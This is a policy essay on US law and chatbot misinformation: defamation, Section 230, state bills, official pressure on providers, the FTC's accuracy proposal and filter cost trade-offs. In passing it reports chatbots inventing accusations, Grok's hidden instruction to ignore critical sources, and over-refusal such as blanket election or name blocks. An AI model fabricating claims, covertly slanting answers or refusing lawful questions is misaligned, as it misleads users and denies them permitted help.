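Defamation law also gives providers a reason to refuse. Browning recounts how ChatGPT accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to print either man's name. Such a filter stops the libel, but it also blocks every true statement about the person and anyone else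 with the same name.

### Who wrote the answer? Section 230

Social networks rarely have to defend such suits because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It forbids treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user posts on Facebook that Walters is an embezzler, Walters can sue the user but not Facebook.

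Section 230's protection depends on the words coming from someone else. It defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When ChatGPT invents an accusation, no other person has supplied it, and OpenAI built and runs the system that did. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer say that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Google's motion to dismiss the Starbuck case relied on arguments about publication, malice and damages, not on Section 230.

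It is less clear whether immunity covers AI search. If a chatbot quotes a false sentence from a news site word for word and links to it, the site provided the information, and the chatbot's provider has a reasonable claim to immunity. The claim is less certain for a faithful paraphrase. If the model merges two people with the same name or adds a crime that no source mentioned, the model generated the falsehood, and the defence should fail. A provider could also argue that the user supplied the content through the prompt, but this is persuasive only if the user dictated the false claim.

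A provider that Section 230 does not protect can still invoke the First Amendment. In a defamation case, it can insist that the plaintiff prove fault. If it is charged under a misinformation law, it can argue that the state is punishing protected speech.

### What happened in California and New York

California passed two laws against election deepfakes in September 2024. AB 2839 let recipients sue people who knowingly or recklessly distributed certain deceptive AI-made or altered content about candidates, election officials or voting equipment near an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws. X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also brought challenges.

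Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had less restrictive options, including correcting false content with its own speech. AB 2839 allowed parody only with a label, in lettering so large that it could have filled Kohls's whole screen. Mendez also ruled against AB 2655 that month, holding that Section 230 barred California from imposing those duties on platforms for their users' posts.

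The Section 230 ruling would not help a chatbot provider much if its own model wrote the falsehood. The First Amendment ruling would help more, because AB 2839 failed even though it was narrower than a general ban, covering only elections and requiring a guilty state of mind.

New York bill A222A, from the 2025–26 legislative session, would instead make businesses liable when their chatbot gives a user misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information that results in financial loss or other demonstrable harm. If it does not become law by the end of the session, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

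Because it requires actual harm, the bill avoids the main fault the Court found in the Stolen Valor Act. It would be easy to defend if a shop's chatbot misstated the refund policy and a customer lost money, but much harder to defend if a general chatbot gave a mistaken account of a vaccine dispute and the user acted on it. "Misleading" and "contradictory" can describe a fair summary of conflicting evidence. A court would probably require some proof of fault before making a provider pay for an answer on a public controversy.

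### Laws that could survive

A law requiring providers to disclose plain facts has the best chance of being upheld. Lyons expects courts to apply a milder test to many transparency rules than to rules about content. A state could probably require a notice that the user is talking to an AI system that makes mistakes, and perhaps a link to the election office beside answers about voting. It would have more trouble requiring providers to explain their views on misinformation. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social networks to report how they defined and handled categories such as disinformation, because the requirement forced them to speak on controversial subjects.

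A narrow law on voting procedure could probably go further and forbid some false statements. The Supreme Court remarked in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That would cover a campaigner who sets up a bot to give out the wrong election date. An ordinary chatbot error involves no such intent, so to cover it, a legislature could make the provider liable only after the election office had reported the error. If the provider then did not fix it, a court could order a correction.

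The remaining option is liability for proven harm, which already exists for defamation and fraud. A legislature could extend it to cases where a false answer causes financial loss or injury, provided that the law required fault and covered only subjects with checkable answers. Liability without fault for everything a chatbot says would recreate the problem the bookseller faced in *Smith*.

A law could survive a court challenge and still make chatbots less useful. Under the voting rule, a provider could avoid all risk of liability by refusing every question about elections, as Google did in 2024. A compulsory test of whether chatbots answer lawful questions, like China's, would limit such refusals, but an American provider could object that the test forces it to speak, and *Moody* would support the objection. A legislature could instead reward the behaviour it wants, for example by exempting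 providers from liability if they answer from the election office's current data and link to it.

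## Can a government shape a chatbot's answers without a misinformation law?

Even if the courts would strike down a ban on false answers, a US official may still be able to change what a chatbot tells people by threatening to enforce another law against the provider, attaching conditions to a government contract, or making a quiet request. Under the First Amendment, officials may criticise a company's speech and ask the company to change it, but they may not coerce the company into suppressing speech.

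### When a request becomes a threat

The leading case on the difference between government persuasion and coercion is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable books, but gave it no power to ban anything. The commission sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution for obscenity, and gave the lists to the police. After visits from a police officer, one paperback distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional because, although the distributor was legally free to ignore the notices, people rarely ignore a thinly veiled threat of prosecution.

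The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) to Maria Vullo, who oversaw insurers and banks in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she had offered the insurance market Lloyd's leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be coercion if true. An official may denounce the NRA and urge companies to drop it, but may not use the powers of the office to punish or suppress its views.

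Courts decide whether a message was a threat by looking at its wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The ruling did not establish that Vullo had done what the NRA alleged. In 2025 an appeals court held that she was immune from damages anyway, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

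In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users challenged the Biden administration's efforts to get platforms to remove posts about COVID-19, vaccines and other subjects. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing to sue in federal court, so it did not decide whether the government had coerced the platforms. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could fix. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had begun doing so before some of the contacts with officials, so the plaintiffs could not connect particular removals to particular officials. They also sought an order against future pressure but could not show that more harm was likely.

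A chatbot user would find it even harder to get standing than the *Murthy* plaintiffs did. Those plaintiffs could point to deleted posts, but a chatbot user cannot tell what caused a refusal, let alone whether an official asked for it. A provider that receives a threatening letter from an official has a much better chance in court, but only if it is willing to fight that official.

### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

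In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent demand letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about how their chatbots had answered when asked to put the five most recent presidents in order of their records on antisemitism. *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump* (Brown, 2025) reports that Bailey complained in a press release that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Donald Trump last. The release cited the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem. It also accused Microsoft's Copilot of giving a misleading answer, but did not say where Copilot had ranked Trump.

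Bailey framed this as consumer protection, arguing that the companies advertised neutral facts but delivered propaganda. He demanded "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a curated response. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that the demand could cover almost every record of how a company trains a language model. Bailey also raised the possible loss of Section 230 immunity, although that law probably does not protect a chatbot's own sentences.

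The letters look like coercion under *Vullo*. Bailey could investigate and sue the companies, he named the law he might use, and he objected to a political opinion that Missouri could not have banned. Although an attorney general may ask whether a company's advertising is true, no fact can settle who was the best president on antisemitism. Bailey also said he was resisting a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President". According to Platformer, he sent no letter to xAI, although its chatbot Grok had been calling itself "MechaHitler". That is hard to explain if he was concerned about what chatbots tell people about antisemitism. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar, told Platformer that Bailey could not threaten a consumer protection case to change how a chatbot ranks Trump.

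No court has tested that view. Bailey never sued, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, and has since left office. The companies did not publicly challenge him either. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that the legal rule matters little if companies would rather appease an official than resist. She also suggested that winning in court might not have been Bailey's main aim, since he could use an embarrassing internal email to shame a company into changing its policies. It is unknown whether any of the four chatbots changed its ranking because of the letters.

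The letters were awkward for Bailey because he had represented Missouri in *Murthy*, where the state argued that federal officials violated the First Amendment by pressuring companies over speech.

### The House committee's letters

Four months before Bailey wrote, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, made the opposite complaint in letters to 16 technology companies. He asked whether the Biden administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products. The letters were requests for documents, although Platformer calls them subpoenas.

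Jordan's letters are harder to classify as coercion than Bailey's because they asked about past dealings with the government and did not demand that any chatbot answer differently. Congress may investigate whether federal agencies have abused their power, and if officials did threaten AI companies, the public should know. *Vullo* would apply equally to a threat from the Biden administration and one from Missouri.

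A committee chair can follow a letter with a subpoena or a public hearing. A company might drop a restriction it had chosen freely, such as one on election falsehoods, to keep Jordan from portraying it as a result of pressure from Biden. Platformer argues that similar campaigns worked on social networks, and cites Meta's decision to stop fact-checking political speech and YouTube's decision to stop removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. Both changes followed complaints from conservatives, but the companies may also have wanted to save money or avoid disputes with users, so the timing doesn't prove that the complaints caused the changes.

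### How the FTC would treat a slanted answer

Bailey's idea that a slanted answer can be a deceptive business practice reappeared in a federal proposal a year later. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace differing state AI laws with a single national policy. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". On 1 July 2026 the FTC announced a proposed policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems (FTC, 2026).

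Two commissioners, both Republicans, approved it 2–0. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) adds that the president can now remove commissioners at will, which makes them more likely to follow his priorities.

The FTC's argument starts with advertising. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, which the FTC has long defined as those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC says that AI companies have told the public, directly and through the kind of product they sell, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing the FTC quotes, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

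As evidence that consumers rely on a chatbot's answers, the FTC cites a figure from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking. The FTC would regard it as deception if a company advertised accuracy while secretly training its model to put some other objective first. Its example is a developer that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts.

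The proposal exempts errors that nobody chose, such as a court case that a model invents because of its technical limits. It therefore does not cover most of the mistakes that audits have found in chatbots' answers about elections.

In February 2025, Grok had a hidden instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. This instruction fits the FTC's theory better than the FTC's own example does, because xAI was promoting Grok as truth-seeking at the time. xAI could reply that it had not approved the instruction.

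The theory could also apply to a company that gives in to officials. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the FTC's examples include changing outputs in response to political or public pressure. If OpenAI had quietly moved Trump up its ranking to satisfy Bailey, that change might itself have been deceptive.

### How a company could cure the problem

The FTC would let a company pursue objectives other than accuracy if it clearly told users it was doing so. As Frankfurt Kurnit explains, the notice would have to be prominent enough to change what users would otherwise believe. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and neither, probably, would a single notice that later moved into the fine print. The more the product departed from what people expect, the more visible and persistent the notice would have to be. For a chatbot, that might mean a message beside every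 answer on an affected subject.

PPC Land notes that the FTC does not say where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins. The FTC accepts that consumers would not expect a chatbot to produce content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect, so a provider need not announce that it blocks such material. That allowance does not cover the lawful political requests that chatbots sometimes decline. Under the FTC's theory, deflecting such a request or omitting material from the answer would probably be riskier for the provider than openly refusing, because an open refusal does not mislead the user in the same way.

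### The argument about Colorado

Much of the proposal concerns Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which has little to do with chatbots' answers to political questions. The act was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", the unfair treatment of protected groups by AI systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. The FTC argues that a developer might alter a correct output to avoid liability for unequal results. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the agency as saying that a state law requiring a company to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. Federal law would then preempt, or override, the state law.

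Colorado had already abandoned much of the law when the FTC made its proposal. xAI sued over the original act in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case, and a court blocked enforcement. In May, the legislature replaced the act with rules that take effect in January 2027. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes the disputed regulations as already repealed. The FTC says in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

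Federal law can preempt a state law without an explicit provision if nobody can obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) object that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. They add that a policy statement lacks the force of law and cannot preempt anything.

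The FTC's solution, a clear notice to users, also weakens its case. If the notice cures the deception, a company can obey both governments by adjusting its output to comply with Colorado's law and telling users it has done so. The FTC would then have to show that Colorado's law obstructs Section 5, which is harder when a notice can remove the only obstacle. No court has ruled on the theory.

### Objections to the proposal

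The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners argue that no neutral model exists for the FTC to protect. A newly trained model has little practical use until its developers teach it which kinds of answers to prefer, and those choices reflect human values. A single claim can be right or wrong, but the groups think calling a whole model accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's algorithm accurate.

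The FTC could reply that it only needs to prove that a company knew the correct answer and had its model give a different one, and that this doesn't require a neutral model. That approach would work for a date or a statistic but badly for "historical injustices", because historians who agree on the dates can still disagree about which events matter.

The First Amendment objection is more serious. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, compares a provider's rules for its model with a social network's moderation policies, which a Supreme Court majority treated as protected expression in *Moody*. The government may not use consumer law to correct what it sees as an ideological imbalance in private speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers, with an agency forcing any paper that put ideology before accuracy to carry a prominent,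 permanent notice.

The best reply is that the FTC would regulate what companies claim about their products while leaving companies free to build what they like. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) points out that people ask AI systems for financial, legal and medical help, which gives the FTC some reason to treat these systems differently from newspapers. But to prove that a company had steered its model away from accuracy, the FTC would usually have to decide what the accurate answer was. The FTC's examples are also politically one-sided. It warns about "so-called 'equity'" but not, for instance, about a model trained to flatter the president.

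The required notice raises a separate problem. Courts usually let the government make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but a statement that a company puts ideology before accuracy is closer to an admission of fault. The FTC doesn't prescribe any wording, so a provider could write a more neutral notice, such as one saying that the model follows the company's published rules on political subjects, but it couldn't know in advance whether the FTC would accept it.

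Critics also doubt that consumers expect what the FTC says they expect. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations cite surveys in which many people distrust AI. They add that the FTC does not name any consumer whom a company deceived by complying with a state AI law. In the FTC's defence, people who distrust AI in general may still believe a particular answer, and a specific promise can mislead the people who rely on it. The FTC acted on that basis against DoNotPay, which had claimed its chatbot could replace a lawyer. A case over the promise that Grok was "truth-seeking" would resemble the DoNotPay case much more than a case based on the general belief that chatbots are helpful would.

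Civil rights groups worry most about hiring, lending and housing. The ACLU argues that discrimination in these decisions is conduct, which governments may regulate, and that reducing it can make a system more accurate. In one example, a LinkedIn algorithm promoted men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law fears that companies will weaken their protections against discrimination to avoid trouble with the FTC. The FTC could respond that some corrections make predictions less accurate, and that a business paying for the predictions should know. That would justify disclosing the correction to the business, but not overriding the state's law.

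The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that shares the FTC's dislike of state AI laws, also opposed the proposal. Its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws in the United States, mostly at the state level, and warns that companies cannot build a different chatbot for each of them. It nevertheless calls the proposal a "Pandora's Box," rejects "algorithmic speech policing" by a federal agency, and wants Congress to set national rules. The FTC's best answer is that it is only explaining a law Congress has already passed, but Congress wrote that law to stop deceptive trade, and the FTC would be using it to judge political slant.

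### Has the FTC made it final?

The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed, and there has been no sign of a final text since.

Adopting the FTC's proposed policy statement would not create new legal duties. The FTC would still have to bring a case against a company and prove deception. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, but BCLP also tells clients to review their AI tools and disclosures carefully. Steptoe, another law firm, suggests in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) that companies check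 whether their public claims about accuracy match what they train their models to do. Companies that take this advice may change their products before the FTC adopts the statement.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners compare the FTC's proposed statement with the notices in *Bantam Books*, which were not binding either. The comparison is strained for now, because the FTC addressed a whole industry and invited comments, whereas Rhode Island's commission named particular books and the police followed up. But if the FTC cited the statement in a letter to one provider about one political answer, it would be much closer to what the Court condemned.

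### What the government buys

The government can also refuse to buy a chatbot whose answers it dislikes. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes giving accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty. The order lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism.

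In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from vendors, such as the rules for acceptable use and a summary of how the model works. Agencies must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. A vendor that fails to fix a violation can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the system.

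This is probably lawful for the systems that the government uses. An agency has to choose some chatbot, and it may prefer one that suits its work. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners accept that the order may be permissible for federal purchases. But the government may not use its money to control what a company says elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the programme that the government was funding.

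That limit is hard to apply to a foundation model, because retraining the model to satisfy an agency also changes the answers the provider's other customers get. In the month of the order, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. Contracts of that size give companies a reason to cooperate, so a company might change its public product without any demand from the government.

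The order also lets a vendor comply without changing its model. The vendor can be open about the model's ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, so that an agency can see what it is buying.

### Who decides what was accurate?

People who want the law to punish misinformation and people who want it to punish "woke" AI would mostly object to different answers, but both would let an official decide what is true. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks. Under a misinformation law like Singapore's, a minister might call that answer false and order a correction. Under the FTC's theory, an official might say that the accurate answer was less favourable and that the provider had steered the model away from it. The provider would have to satisfy whichever official was in office, and the next one might demand the opposite. The Electronic Frontier Foundation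 and its partners list climate science, vaccine safety and American history as subjects on which a future FTC could use the same power.

The FTC's version is milder in some respects. Unlike Singapore's correction orders, it exempts honest mistakes, and it calls for a notice instead of a change to the answer. But a provider that had to put a permanent warning about ideology beside its vaccine answers might prefer to stop answering questions about vaccines.

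A regulator can check a company's honesty by comparing what it told the public with what it told its model, without ruling on what is true. In the Grok case, a regulator could have shown that xAI promised truth-seeking and secretly excluded critical sources, without deciding whether Musk spreads misinformation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners suggest that a law could require providers to publish their system prompts, which would make such comparisons easier. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about prompts. A prompt already exists as text, so publishing it would not force a company to describe its own beliefs.

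A published prompt would reveal nothing about what the company did in training, though. Outsiders would also need a way to check that the published prompt was the one in use, as the gap in xAI's public archive showed.

### Requests made in private

Bailey published his letters and the FTC invited public comment, but officials can also privately ask a provider to change an answer. In 2026 the Oversight Board tried to find out how often this happens by sending freedom-of-information requests to 16 public bodies in five countries. Board member Asare-Kyei describes the results in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (2026).

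The Board asked whether each body had contacted AI companies for any of four purposes:

- to get users' prompts, or combined data about prompts;
- to get the answers that models had given to users;
- to have a model produce, or not produce, specific information;
- to have a model promote or avoid particular opinions or factual claims.

It also asked for the legal basis of any such requests and for examples. None of the 16 bodies provided the information.

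| Country | Bodies asked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6 | All said they had no such information or no relevant policy |
| Germany | 1 | Said it had no such information or no relevant policy |
| India | 4 | Three said they had no such information or no relevant policy; the Election Commission cited trade secrets and commercial confidence |
| South Africa | 1 | No formal response |
| United Kingdom | 4 | Two said they had no such information or no relevant policy; one cited cost; the police would not confirm or deny holding most of it |

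Many of these replies may be true. The Board chose the countries partly because their governments often ask social media companies to remove posts or hand over data, but those governments may not yet have made similar requests about chatbots. An official could also have made a request by telephone, or an agency could have read the question narrowly. The replies are therefore weak evidence that governments have not tried to influence chatbots. India's electronics and information technology ministry was among the bodies that reported no information or no policy, yet in March 2024 it had publicly advised AI companies to get permission before offering unreliable models. That advisory may have fallen outside the Board's questions.

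The Indian Election Commission's reply is more suggestive, because an agency that has never dealt with AI companies would have few trade secrets to protect. The commission upheld its refusal when the Board appealed. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said an answer would cost too much, then did not reply when the Board narrowed its request. Neither response proves that officials asked companies to change their chatbots' answers. The exercise also left out the United States and China, whose governments have obvious means of influencing the largest providers.

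Companies could fill some of the gap, but they disclose little in their reports. According to Asare-Kyei, Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests they receive for users' prompts and the model's replies, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected. Those figures cover surveillance of users, so they would not include a request to make a chatbot kinder to a president. In its published policy on government requests to remove or restrict content, OpenAI mentions human rights and says it may inform users. The policy describes how OpenAI intends to handle such requests, but not whether it has received any.

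Under a law that FIRE has proposed, the Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act, federal officials would have to report any contact they have with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. Disclosure by officials has an advantage over company reports, because a company that wants to keep an official's goodwill has little reason to reveal that official's requests. FIRE also suggests similar state laws, which would be needed to cover a state official like Bailey.

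The proposal would not apply to foreign governments, so a request from Thailand about its king would stay private unless the provider disclosed it. An official might also argue that a conversation about training data is not about "moderating content". A legislature could prevent that argument by covering any request meant to change a model's answers. With records of these requests, a user could try to connect a change in a chatbot's answers to a particular official, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not do for their deleted posts.

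## Where should a provider draw the line on false or disputed claims?

Officials can argue about what counts as an accurate answer, but the provider has to build software that filters every answer its chatbot gives. That software will let some false answers through and block some true ones. A law that makes providers liable for falsehood penalises them for the false answers they let through, but not for the true answers they block.

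Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 2% are false. The provider adds an output filter that blocks 90% of the false answers but also 5% of the true ones.

| | False answers | True answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Shown | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 67,000 blocked answers, 49,000 (73%) are true. The filter blocks only a small share of true answers, but that is still a large number because true answers outnumber false ones by 49 to 1. For the provider, the filter is still a success, because it cuts the share of falsehoods among the answers people see from 2% to about 0.2%. Each of the 2,000 falsehoods that get through could lead to a complaint or a lawsuit, whereas users who missed a true answer will rarely know there was one.

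The share of blocked answers that are true depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. In the June 2026 audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, 12% of the English answers to American voters were wrong or outdated. At that error rate, only 29% of the answers this filter blocked would be true. If fewer than about 5% of all answers were false, most of the blocked answers would be true. The 5% rate of wrongful blocking is an average across topics. A filter could block almost no true answers about cooking and a third of those about politicians and still average 5%.

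### How sure should a provider be before it blocks an answer?

Call the cost of a missed falsehood P, the cost of a wrongly blocked truth L, and the probability that a given answer is false p. Showing the answer has an expected cost of p × P, because it does harm only if it is false. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, because the user loses something only if it is true. Blocking is therefore cheaper when p × P is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to:

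p > L / (P + L)

| A missed falsehood costs | Block if the probability of falsehood exceeds |
|---|---|
| as much as a blocked truth | 50% |
| 4 times as much | 20% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

In the last case, the provider should block an answer that is 98% likely to be true. If it had no filter and knew only that 2% of the answers on some subject were false, it would do best to refuse the whole subject. Google may have reasoned similarly when it stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections. A filter improves on a total block because it separates riskier answers from safer ones. In the example, 27% of the answers the filter flags are false, so using it is worthwhile if a missed falsehood is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a blocked truth.

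Liability raises P for the provider but hardly affects L, most of which falls on users. A provider that could face a large fine for a false answer, but would lose only a little goodwill over a refusal, may sensibly choose a threshold of 1% even if 20% would be better for everyone overall. This leads to collateral censorship even when nobody at the company wants to suppress anything.

The formula covers only showing or blocking an answer, but a provider can also add a correction or a warning. Suppose P is 99, L is 1, and a specific warning prevents 80% of the harm from a false answer but causes a loss of 0.1, in time or confidence, when the answer is true. The provider should then answer plainly if the probability of falsehood is below about 0.1%, add the warning between 0.1% and 4%, and block the answer only above 4%. These numbers are invented, but a warning that most users heed and that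 causes little loss when the answer is true raises the threshold for blocking.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats every answer as either true or false. Whether a minister lied may depend on what the minister knew, and whether a drug works may depend on which trials a reader trusts. In such cases p only measures the confidence of whoever set up the filter, and two honest people could estimate it at 10% and 90%. The stakes also vary with the question. A wrong dose can injure someone, unlike a wrong film release date, so it makes little sense to use one threshold for everything a chatbot says.

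### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), of the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that providers should have a new legal duty. They worry less about spectacular fabrications than about "careless speech", meaning confident, helpful-sounding answers that contain small errors, misleading references, oversimplifications or bias. One such answer does little harm, but they think millions will gradually degrade science, education and shared knowledge. They compare this with environmental damage, which is also hard to trace to an individual victim. Liability law usually requires a person with a provable loss, so it rarely covers this kind of harm.

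One explanation for chatbots' false claims is the way companies build models. A model tends to produce whatever its training text makes likely, so a false claim repeated on many websites can displace a correct one that few people make. The human raters who help train the model also tend to prefer answers that sound confident or match what they already believe. The model's answers are often true because reliable text is common, but truth is not the main design goal.

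The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose would require providers to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to:

- bring their models closer to established facts;
- draw on varied and representative sources, not just on the most frequent claim;
- report to public institutions and civil society on how they do this;
- consult local people on especially contentious subjects, and involve the public in retraining models and designing safeguards.

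The duty concerns how people investigate, debate and justify claims. It does not commit a provider to one official body of knowledge, and no company or government would be the sole judge of truth. That makes it quite different from a Singaporean correction order. The duty would also cover some omissions, since a model that always used the same few newspapers would lack variety in its sources even if every sentence it produced were correct.

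A regulator would struggle to tell whether a provider had breached a law of this kind. Wachter and colleagues concede that the harms of careless speech, which the provider would have to minimise, are intangible and hard to measure. Their outline also sets no limit on refusals. If the penalties were heavy, a provider could reduce its careless speech by having the chatbot say less, and the arithmetic above shows how many true answers could be lost. Drawing on varied sources can also make answers less accurate. For an election date, one official page is better than ten varied sources. On a vaccine, "representative" sources might include popular claims that the evidence has refuted.

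The German case they cite offers a narrower rule that avoids much of this. In 2011 the chairman of a food supplement company sued Google because its search box completed his name with "fraud" and "Scientology". Two lower courts ruled against him, but in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice agreed that the suggestions infringed his rights. Google had argued in effect that the software only reflected other people's searches, but the court held that users expect a suggestion to have something to do with the person they are looking up. Google had to act once someone told it of an infringement, and then prevent similar ones, but it did not have to filter all suggestions in advance.

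A provider that waits for a report will block far fewer true answers. Once a person has shown that a particular claim is false, the next answer repeating it is almost certainly false too, so blocking or correcting it removes little that is true. A duty to guarantee accuracy in advance applies to all 1,000,000 answers, most of which are true. The obligation to prevent similar errors still carries some risk, since a crude fix can block everything about a person, as ChatGPT's filter on certain names did. Wachter and colleagues also note that the chairman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation. The court might not protect anyone from an ordinary error about history or medicine.

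They wrote before the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, and did not expect the law to cover it. The designation lets regulators demand better answers on elections and health, but small errors spread across every subject may not together count as a systemic risk as the Act defines it.

### Leaving the problem to competition

Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues nearly the opposite, that competition can deal with much of the misinformation from chatbots and that strict rules on output would do more harm than good. Some of this competition is between chatbots. A user who gets poor answers from ChatGPT can easily switch to Claude or Gemini, so each provider has a commercial reason to improve. The rest comes from search engines, newspapers, television and books, which people can use to check what a chatbot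 tells them. Zhang thinks it is enough if some users are critical, because providers will want to keep them.

In the twentieth century, American regulators feared that radio would distort democracy and required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way. They dropped this "fairness doctrine" in 1987, after the number of stations and other media had grown. Zhang concludes from this history that governments tend to exaggerate the danger of new media. Strict rules can also protect large companies, because start-ups find it harder to pay for compliance.

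Zhang therefore opposes content bans, licences, rules on training data and a duty to respond to complaints, but supports transparency, ways of tracing AI-generated content, and audits. Zhang also accepts regulation of privacy and copyright, which competition may fail to protect. When someone sues over an answer, courts should look for real harm and then apply the Hand formula, which treats a company as careless if the burden of a precaution would have been less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. For a filter, the formula gives a sensible result only if the burden includes the true answers that users lose, because almost every filter would seem worth having if a court counted only the engineers' wages.

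Competition seems to protect people from unnecessary refusals. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to produce a protest flyer in the Oversight Board's audit, a user could have got one from Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that Google's and Anthropic's models accepted far more controversial requests in 2025 than in 2024. Competition may have contributed to that change, although nobody has shown that it did.

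The argument is weaker for false answers, because competition only discourages errors that users notice. Zhang believes that people can easily tell a good chatbot from a bad one. They probably can when the writing is clumsy or the code is broken, but an answer with a wrong registration deadline or a missing fact looks correct and complete. Zhang cites evidence that most people relied on trustworthy news outlets during the COVID-19 pandemic, but choosing a familiar newspaper is easier than spotting one wrong sentence in a fluent paragraph. If the FTC's figure that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking is even roughly right, few people do the checking that Zhang's argument depends on.

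Zhang and the Oxford researchers, Wachter and colleagues, disagree most sharply about what customers reward. If people prefer accurate answers, competition will make providers more accurate. But the Oxford researchers cite experiments in which people favoured assertive answers and answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not they were correct. A company could then win customers by making its chatbot more agreeable. The researchers admit that evidence on how far users believe chatbots is still limited, so the question is open.

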